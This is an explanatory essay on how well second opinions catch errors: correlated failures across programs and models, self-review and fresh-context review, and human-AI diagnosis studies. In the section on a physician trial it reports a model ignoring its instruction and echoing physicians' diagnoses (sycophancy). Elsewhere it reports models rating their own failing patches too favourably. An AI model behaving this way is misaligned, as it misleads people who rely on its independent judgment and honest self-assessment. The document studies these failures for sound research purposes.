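People make correlated errors too, even when they work separately. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and following the majority. The calculations behind this method assumed that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. In a million random tests, 23 of the programs gave the right result more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the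 tests, about ten times as many as if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The shared faults involved students from both universities. Several came from incomplete geometry. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

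In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Programs in different languages, written by agents from different companies, often failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was again geometrical. Many agents checked whether three points fit inside a circle by drawing the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

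Even so, voting helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made, but almost none of the shared ones. About a third of the groups failed at least once, and those groups averaged 416 failures, close to the worst group's 419.

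This is only one program specification, and evidence on other kinds of code is thin. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that research on AI-written code has mostly measured whether programs work and how much they vary, neither of which shows whether the programs fail together.

### A different model or a better one?

An obvious remedy is to get the second opinion from another developer's model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a way to work out how much this is worth. They consider two models that each judge whether the same claims are true. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that the first and the second model wrongly accept, and let *r* be the correlation between these errors. The share that both accept is:

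shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. They used a simple classifier to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The table below applies these correlations to an invented case in which the first model wrongly accepts 200 out of 1,000 false claims.

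| Second model | False claims both accept | First model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 40 | 160 |
| Equally accurate, same family | 98 | 102 |
| Equally accurate, another family | 82 | 118 |
| Half the error rate, same family | 63 | 137 |

In this example, a second model from the same family exposes about half of the first model's errors. Switching to another family exposes 16 more, while halving the second model's error rate exposes 35 more. In the actual data, the benefit of switching was even smaller. Two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for two from the same family, and with another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models a deployer chooses matters far more than whether they come from the same family.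 Kohli likewise found the highest error correlation, 0.60, between models from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44.

A more accurate second model is therefore usually the better choice, but the best models seem to share more of their remaining errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one model alone.

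That correlation may come partly from errors in the answer key. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, three models with a true error rate of 5% and fully independent errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.40, because all three would be marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key barely affected their estimate, but they report this for the small open models, which make many more errors of their own. Shared error among the strongest models is probably real, but this test may exaggerate it.

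Weaker models make errors that are more independent of the leading models' errors. The error correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% for the three strongest models alone. On a second set of questions, about which answers are safer, the leading models had little advantage in accuracy, and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% correct against 68.0% for the three strongest.

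These results suggest choosing models that are both accurate and different from one another. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested a method for doing so. It starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. On medical exam questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A rival method that put more weight on variety picked some much weaker models early on, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Variety is therefore useful, but not when it requires choosing much less accurate models.

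Turkmen and colleagues also prove that adding more models can reduce errors only so far. In their mathematical model, each answer depends partly on a difficulty that all the models share and partly on chance. When the shared part is as strong as it was on the medical questions, an unlimited number of models that are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong on 12.8% of cases, even if their answers were combined in the best possible way. To do better, a deployer needs more accurate models or something that makes different errors, such as a person or a mechanical check.

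### Asking the same model again

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model again in a new session. This differs from having a model review its own answer because each attempt starts from the question alone. Ron and colleagues cite earlier studies in which generating several programs with one model, or taking the most consistent result, improved performance on coding problems.

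Asking a model the same question repeatedly only helps with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right in 60% of its attempts, a majority of 15 attempts will be right 79% of the time. If it gets another question right in only 40% of its attempts, the majority will be right just 21% of the time. More attempts make the majority answer to that second question more consistently wrong, so repeated questioning is also a poor test for overconfidence.

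Superficial changes do little to increase a panel's effective votes. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the possible labels and made the models' answers more random, and the panel's effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Hossain and colleagues trained the same small model twice from different random starting points. Including the second copy in a panel added 0.11 of a vote.

### Disagreement as an alarm

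A panel can be more useful for deciding which cases a person should check than for settling the answers. Kohli's published rates for the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs show how this would work.

| Vote among the nine models | Cases | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 290 | 29 |
| One dissenter | 178 | 140 | 38 |
| More than one dissenter | 503 | 290 | 213 |

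If a person reviewed every case with any disagreement, they would see 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have to review 68% of all cases. Reviewing only the cases with more than one dissenter would cover 213 errors and about half of all cases. The 29 unanimous errors would get through either way, so while disagreement is a good reason to review a case, agreement is only moderate evidence that the answer is right. This was a hard task with many disputed items, so a panel would probably flag fewer cases in more routine work.

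Researchers can find some of the errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models accept both, they share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. But the check misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

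To find out how much a particular second model adds, a deployer has to test both models on cases with known answers. Hossain and colleagues used about 100, while Kohli's estimates became stable at 200 to 300. A hundred may be too few for accurate models, because a first model that is right 90% of the time will make only about ten errors on which to compare the two.

More sophisticated voting rules have produced only small gains. Standard alternatives to a simple majority closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's real panel and the simulated independent one. Hossain and colleagues tested two rules designed to correct for shared errors. Neither rule met the team's preset criteria for a useful improvement in any of the 11 fact-checking and coding settings they tried.

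The effective number of votes can also be a misleading measure of safety. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together on some items. As they altered more of the key, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though more of the answers that passed the vote were wrong. It is safer to count directly how many of the first model's errors the second model disagrees with, and how many correct answers it also disputes.

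## Can a model check its own work?

The simplest way to review a model's output is to have the same model do it. Coding agents already review their own changes to programs. Institutions rarely let people do the same. A clerk who enters a payment cannot also release it, and scientists do not referee their own papers. Auditors call this rule separation of duties. Banks often apply it as the four-eyes principle, which requires a second person to approve a decision before it takes effect.

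The rule makes fraud harder, because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. It also guards against honest mistakes, since people tend to defend what they have done. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research in which people committed more to a failing course of action because they had started it, and rated an option more highly after choosing it. Even authors who aren't defensive can miss their own mistakes, because they reread the work with the same gaps in knowledge they had when they wrote it.

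A model's earlier replies form part of its context, the text from which it produces its next words. A confident answer there might bias its later judgement towards agreement, even though the model has no pride to protect.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct errors in their own replies as readily as the same errors in a user's message. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" into the model's reply before letting the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains the wrong answer and the model responds to it. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message can produce the right answer, so missing knowledge cannot explain why it leaves the error in its own reply. The benchmark has 2,047 such errors, ranging from wrong answers to trivial questions like this one to mistakes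 in long mathematical solutions.

Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% when it was in the model's own reply, a blind spot of 57.2%. Its blind spot averaged 41.4% over all three sets of questions, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 64.5% for 14 open models. The two Claude models were the only closed ones in the comparison, because few developers let outsiders write words into a model's reply.

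Tsui then added "Wait" after the wrong answer, which shrank the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average. On school mathematics problems, their accuracy after their own errors rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error was the user's. One word cannot have taught the models arithmetic, so they must already have been able to correct the errors. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

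The cause seems to lie in the training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in collections of training examples. In five collections for ordinary chat models, the median example contained none. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People polish their writing, so the finished text that models learn from rarely shows an author correcting a mistake. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples with many self-corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Almost none of those examples were mathematical, yet the model got better at correcting mathematics, which suggests that it had learned a habit rather than new facts.

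Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in this test. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure is probably a poor guide to how they handle a mistake halfway through a problem, which is a different task from judging finished work.

### Rating a finished patch

Khullar and colleagues had models write patches, or proposed code changes, for real software faults and then rate each patch's correctness out of ten. The software's own tests determined whether a patch worked. In one setting, the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In another, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and a user then asked for a rating. In the third, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

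The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the turn after writing it | 0.92 |
| In the same reply | 0.89 |

When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it rated a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs. When it rated them in the same reply that produced them, this happened in about 11 of 100. Ratings in the same reply rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. If all the ratings had risen equally, a deployer could have compensated by requiring a higher rating.

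When the patches came from a different model, the position in the conversation made no difference and the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-check on code the model didn't write will therefore overestimate its reliability. The 0.99 may also overstate how well fresh reviews work, because the faults come from public software projects and the models may have seen the real fixes in training.

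In a companion experiment, models rated the security risk of unsafe code. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the code was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, so where the code appears matters much more than a label saying who wrote it. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. This is hard to reconcile with Tsui's result for reasoning models, unless learning to catch mistakes while working does not carry over to judging finished work.

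*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in mathematics. A model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers retrained the model, giving accurate assessment of its own proof 24% of the weight in its reward. Afterwards, when it could not fully solve a competition problem, it usually identified the real faults in its attempt. A deployer that rents a model cannot retrain it, but can have it check its work in a new session.

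### What a fresh context catches

A fresh context is a new session in which the model is given the work but not the conversation that produced it. Starting one takes a single extra request. The closest a human author can come is to set a draft aside for a month, and even then the author remembers writing it.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that checks each solution separately from the reasoning that led to it. They found that the model then noticed flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to its own conclusion. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of a set of doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were right. It did better than the same base model without the agent's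 structure. But Aletheia also revises its solutions and uses specially written prompts, so the separate checking may account for only part of the gain.

A model can reject its own work when it checks that work in a separate session. *QED* (2026), an open-source system for writing proofs, separates the prover from the verifier because the two reasoned in circles when they shared a context. In one set of trials, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs by the same model. That count does not show how many of the rejections were justified.

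The most direct measurement is less encouraging. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own work under four conditions. The pieces included Python functions, tutorials and scripts for talks, and each contained five planted errors.

| Reviewing session | Planted errors found | Share of findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
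| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |

The fresh session found no more errors than the session that wrote the work, but raised fewer false alarms. In the first version of the paper, Song reported that fresh sessions beat an ordinary self-review, but withdrew the claim after an audit could not confirm that the records of one same-session run were genuine model output. The only clear difference left is that a fresh review beats a second review in the same session.

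This test may underrate fresh sessions. The model had planted the errors in separate sessions, so the same-session reviewer was not judging its own mistakes and had little attachment to them. The work was in Korean, but in one run most of the fresh reviews were in English, which may have caused the matching software to miss some correct findings. Song also could not check the remaining same-model records against raw output. The study is therefore weak evidence about attachment, but it does show that a fresh review can miss nearly three quarters of the errors in a document, at least if the matching software is roughly right.

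*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested reviewers on a model's natural errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A separate call to the same model, given only the problem and the solution, flagged 41 of the 48 wrong answers but also 18 of the 52 right ones. A model from another family, gpt-oss-20b, flagged 27 of the wrong answers and only one of the right ones.

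Which reviewer is better depends on whether a person or the original model handles the flagged answers. If a person checks them all, self-review misses fewer errors than the other model (seven against 21) but gives that person more answers to check (59 against 28). If the original model revises them without human review, self-review is the worse choice. It raised the number of right answers from 52 to 58, an increase small enough to be chance, while review by the other model raised it to 64. Self-review also flagged 18 right answers as wrong, but the model kept 15 of them and changed only three to wrong answers.

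In this pilot with one small model, the self-reviewer was too harsh rather than too lenient, so a reviewer with no attachment to the work can still judge it poorly.

### Errors that survive a fresh context

Models can usually recognise planted errors, but their natural errors often come from missing information, which a new session would lack too. Tsui showed three small open models errors they had made, presented as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Attachment to their own answers can explain the original errors in those cases, but the rest may be due to missing information. Larger models probably recognise more of their own errors, but nobody seems to have repeated this test on them.

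A model also repeats some errors on every attempt. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that errors that vary between attempts become much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors do not and may even become more common. All four types of error detection in the study struggled with the repeated errors. These errors often differed between models, though, which is a reason to use a second model even though models share some errors.

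Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one of them combined with a review by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. On average, a fresh review and a same-session review both found 59.9% of the errors that either found. That overlap is at least as large as the overlap between two fresh reviews (52.2%), so opening a new session did not noticeably change which errors the model found. These figures for pairs of reviews come from the most favourable run. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 also did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer.

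Even many fresh reviews can miss an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve independent rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong. OSVerify, a system running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places in the draft. It splits a proof into pieces, lists possible errors in each, and uses a separate model call to judge whether each suspected error is real.

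Liu is an author of the proof and presents OSVerify as one of the group's own systems, so this case alone proves little. But a test on 200 marked solutions to mathematics problems supports it. When the older gpt-oss-120b model rejected no more than 5% of correct solutions, a single review caught 54.4% of the wrong ones, a vote among 16 reviews caught 69.2%, and OSVerify caught 84.7%. All three methods used the same model, so how closely the reviewer has to look matters a good deal.

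A deployer that uses a model to check its own work should therefore run the check in a new session and have the model examine the work piece by piece. The new session can still include the original request. Song's reviewers found somewhat fewer errors when they had the request, but the difference could be chance, and a reviewer without it cannot tell whether the work answers the question. The deployer should also test the check on errors the model itself made, because testing it on planted errors or other authors' mistakes can make it look more reliable than it is.

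To check facts from outside the document, a model needs a source as well as a fresh session. A new session shown the Birmingham police report would have had no bias toward its claim about a match against West Ham, but it would have needed a fixture list to find that the match never took place.

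## Does a human second opinion help?

People learn medicine or law differently than language models do, and they can find out things that are not in the text a model receives. A human reviewer should therefore be less likely than a second model to repeat the first model's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors and models the same written cases and check their answers against a known diagnosis.

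### Doctors and models on the same cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 2,133 written cases from an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Zöller and colleagues gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. They then combined the answers of physicians and models with a formula that scores every diagnosis:

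score = sum over all judges of (judge's weight ÷ rank the judge gave it)

Each judge's weight depends on its accuracy on a separate set of cases. A diagnosis earns a judge's full weight if ranked first and half if ranked second. Suppose a model has a weight of 1.5 and two physicians have a weight of 1 each. The model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. The physicians each rank a different disease first, and both rank the clot second. The clot scores 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75 and beats pneumonia, which scores 1.5, even though nobody ranked the clot first. Right answers tend to earn points from more judges than any one wrong answer does.

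Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding one physician improved every model's results. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The gains came from cases that one side missed and the other did not. The best model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and individual physicians left it off in 49%. But a single physician listed the right diagnosis in about 30% of the cases the best model missed. Someone who read both lists would find it in about 76% of all cases, compared with 66% from the model's list alone. If five physicians' combined list replaced the single physician's, the figure would be about 85%. Part of this gain comes from having more diagnoses to read.

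Physicians' and models' errors were not fully independent. The published percentages imply that the best model and a physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with about 17% if their errors had been independent. That is an error correlation of about 0.3, close to what Gorbett and colleagues found between models from different families. When two models were both wrong, they often put the same wrong diagnosis first. A physician and a model did so much less often, so many of their shared failures would show up as disagreements, which someone can investigate.

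Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper bound on what a clinic could expect. Editors chose the cases partly for their educational value, which may have excluded both very rare and very common illnesses. A written case also includes the facts that a doctor would have to obtain by questioning and examining the patient. Adding a physician improved the best model least, so a physician would probably add less to today's much stronger models. A formula combined the answers, so no physician or model saw another's answer, as they usually would in a hospital.

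### When the model sees the doctor's answer

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had seventy American physicians work through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. In one group, the model gave its opinion before the physician did. In the other, physicians first wrote down their diagnoses and pasted them into the model along with the case. The model then listed its own diagnoses and compared the two lists.

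*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the trial's preprint, reports that the model was instructed to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". While running the sessions, a team member noticed that it did not seem to be doing so. Everett and colleagues then took 29 cases from each group and compared the model's diagnoses with those the physicians had first written down. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answer, compared with 3% when it had answered first. The difference was smaller for recommended next steps, which overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

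Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, even against the evidence. The comparison is small, and they thought of it only after the trial. It also measures agreement rather than error, and a model that repeats a correct diagnosis does no harm. But physicians may see the model repeat their own three diagnoses and mistake this for independent confirmation. Newer models may be less prone to sycophancy than GPT-4, but a deployer can avoid relying on that by sending the model the case without the physician's answer. This is safer than including the answer and telling the model to ignore it.

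### When the doctor sees the model's answer

The opposite influence, automation bias, has a longer history. It is a person's tendency to accept a machine's answer when their own judgment or the evidence should have led them to reject it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured automation bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into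 the recommendations for three cases.

Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and for the single most likely diagnosis it was 18.3 points. Only three of the six cases had planted errors, so the loss on those three was probably about twice as large as these averages. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

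The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Other experiments suggest that bad advice can have this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below its unaided level.

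Experience only partly protects human reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

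These experiments used far more errors than a good current model would make on similar cases, so they are weak evidence of how much harm automation bias does overall. They are better evidence of how well people catch the errors that do occur, and the results are bad. A radiologist who is right 82% of the time alone is right less than half the time after seeing a wrong answer from the model, and so is a weaker check on the model than the 82% suggests.

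### Counting the errors that people and models share

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a way for a hospital to test, before adopting a model, whether its own clinicians would catch the model's errors. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's output. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both sets of answers against a reference standard chosen beforehand. Each case falls into one of four groups.

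Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

In the example, the clinicians are wrong in 95 of 1,000 cases (9.5%) and the model in 75 (7.5%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71%). Instead, both are wrong in 15 (1.5%), 2.1 times as many.

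Under the proposed decision rule, a hospital might refuse any model whose rate of shared errors is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts, which here means more than 0.86%. With only 15 shared errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from 0.9% to 2.5%, but all of it lies above the limit, so the model fails. If the interval had included the limit, the hospital would have had to assess more cases or restrict the model's use. Amoei and colleagues also want a separate, tighter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm. If such harm occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital needs about 1,000 cases to see it ten times.

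Passing the test takes far more cases. At these error rates, Amoei and colleagues calculate that a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. If the errors are independent, the expected number of shared errors in 1,000 cases is seven, but the upper end of the confidence interval falls below the limit only if the audit finds two or fewer. Few hospitals could have experts settle the right answer in 20,000 cases, let alone do that again whenever the developer changes the model.

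The rule also seems too strict. In the example, the clinicians are right on 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong. If their errors were independent of the model's, they would be right on 68, eight more. The correlation between the clinicians' errors and the model's is only about 0.10, much lower than most of the correlations between models in the experiments above. A hospital that rejected this pair and used a second model as the checker would probably end up with a worse check.

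The four counts are more useful than the ratio. They show how many model errors clinicians working alone would get right, and a hospital can set a limit on the number they would also get wrong. A thousand cases are enough for a rough estimate. The hospital then has to repeat the count with clinicians who can see the model's output, since Qazi and colleagues' results suggest that the 60 could fall considerably. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own cases, so nobody yet knows what figures are typical.

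### The case against human correction

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and three co-authors published an essay on AI and physicians in the medical journal JAMA. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone at a task, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. Their argument contradicts the assumption so far that a human check can only help, even if it helps less than it should.

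They give two reasons. People tend to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, and highly trained experts do this most. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it. This already seems to have happened to some doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. They compare this to chess, where teams of people and computers once beat computers alone but no longer do.

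The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). One of the essay's authors is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI health company, and another has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, so both have a financial interest in the answer. But their argument leads to a testable prediction, and there is a fair amount of evidence on it.

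The broadest evidence is Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, teams of people and AI did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, according to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. The essay relies on a further finding, that teams gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. This supports Emanuel and colleagues where a deployer already knows that the model is better at the task, but not necessarily where the deployer doesn't know, because the comparison picks the better of the two after the results are in.

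Evidence on language models in medicine is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025, but only two for each measure of accuracy. On combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, physicians with a model beat physicians without one by 4.9 points. A new study's result might fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so this average is almost useless for predicting the effect in a particular hospital. Physicians with a model did not reliably beat the model alone.

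Individual trials are more informative. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and marking scheme, but had the physician and the model each produce an assessment before the two were compared. Physicians scored 75% without the model, 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either score with the model. The better procedure seems to have closed most of the gap between physicians using the model and the model alone, though with so few cases the trial could have missed a difference of several points.

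Physicians can also ignore good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet giving them its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. The same person can ignore good advice and also show automation bias, because someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will accept some errors and reject some correct answers.

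### How good does the reviewer have to be?

Simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer with the power to overrule a model does more good than harm. Let *p* be the share of cases the model gets right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The review raises accuracy if

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *s*

or, put differently, if *c* ÷ *s* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If the model is right half of the time, the reviewer only has to correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoil right ones. At 90% accuracy, the rate of correction has to be nine times the rate of spoiling. At 98%, it has to be 49 times as high.

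Two of the comparisons that Emanuel and colleagues cite suggest that many physicians would struggle to meet this condition on difficult cases. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, according to Medical Economics, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302 cases. A Microsoft diagnostic system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

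The table shows what the physicians in the o3 comparison could contribute as blind second readers, who diagnose each case without seeing the model's answer. It also includes the clinicians in Amoei and colleagues' example for comparison. The first row assumes that both percentages apply to the same cases and that the physicians' errors are independent of the model's, which favors the physicians. All figures are per 100 cases.

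| Cases | Model right | Physician right | Model errors the physician gets right | Correct model answers the physician disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases (o3 comparison) | 60 | 16 | 6 | 50 |
| Invented hospital (Amoei and colleagues) | 92.5 | 90.5 | 6 | 8 |

On the complex cases, a physician who insisted on their own diagnosis would correct six errors and introduce 50. A hospital that instead sent every disagreement to a third person would have to recheck more than half of the cases. In the invented hospital, where clinicians are almost as accurate as the model, third-person review would correct nearly as many errors for a small fraction of the work. If the o3 figures are typical, Emanuel and colleagues' warning applies to generalists who review complex cases and make the final decision. However, a specialist in the relevant disease would probably do better than 16%. The figures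 also compare the model with physicians working without it, so they do not measure what a physician would do after seeing its reasoning.

However, their argument does not hold for every way of using human judgment. Most of the models that Zöller and colleagues tested were better than the average physician, yet adding a physician still improved their results because the formula that combined the answers gave the physician limited weight. A less accurate judge can add information as long as their answer does not automatically replace the better one.

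A disagreement can also be useful when the person is wrong. Suppose a physicist checks a model's calculation against their own solution, and the two differ because the physicist dropped a factor of two. If the physicist overrules the model, they replace a right result with a wrong one. Working through the difference instead lets them use the model's calculation as a second opinion and find their own mistake.

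### Who answers first, and who decides

Doctors and laypeople both deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, according to a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In an earlier experiment with chest X-rays, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, in *Who Goes First?* (2022), also found that participants agreed with the AI most when they saw its findings from the start. These results might suggest that the person should always answer before seeing the model's output.

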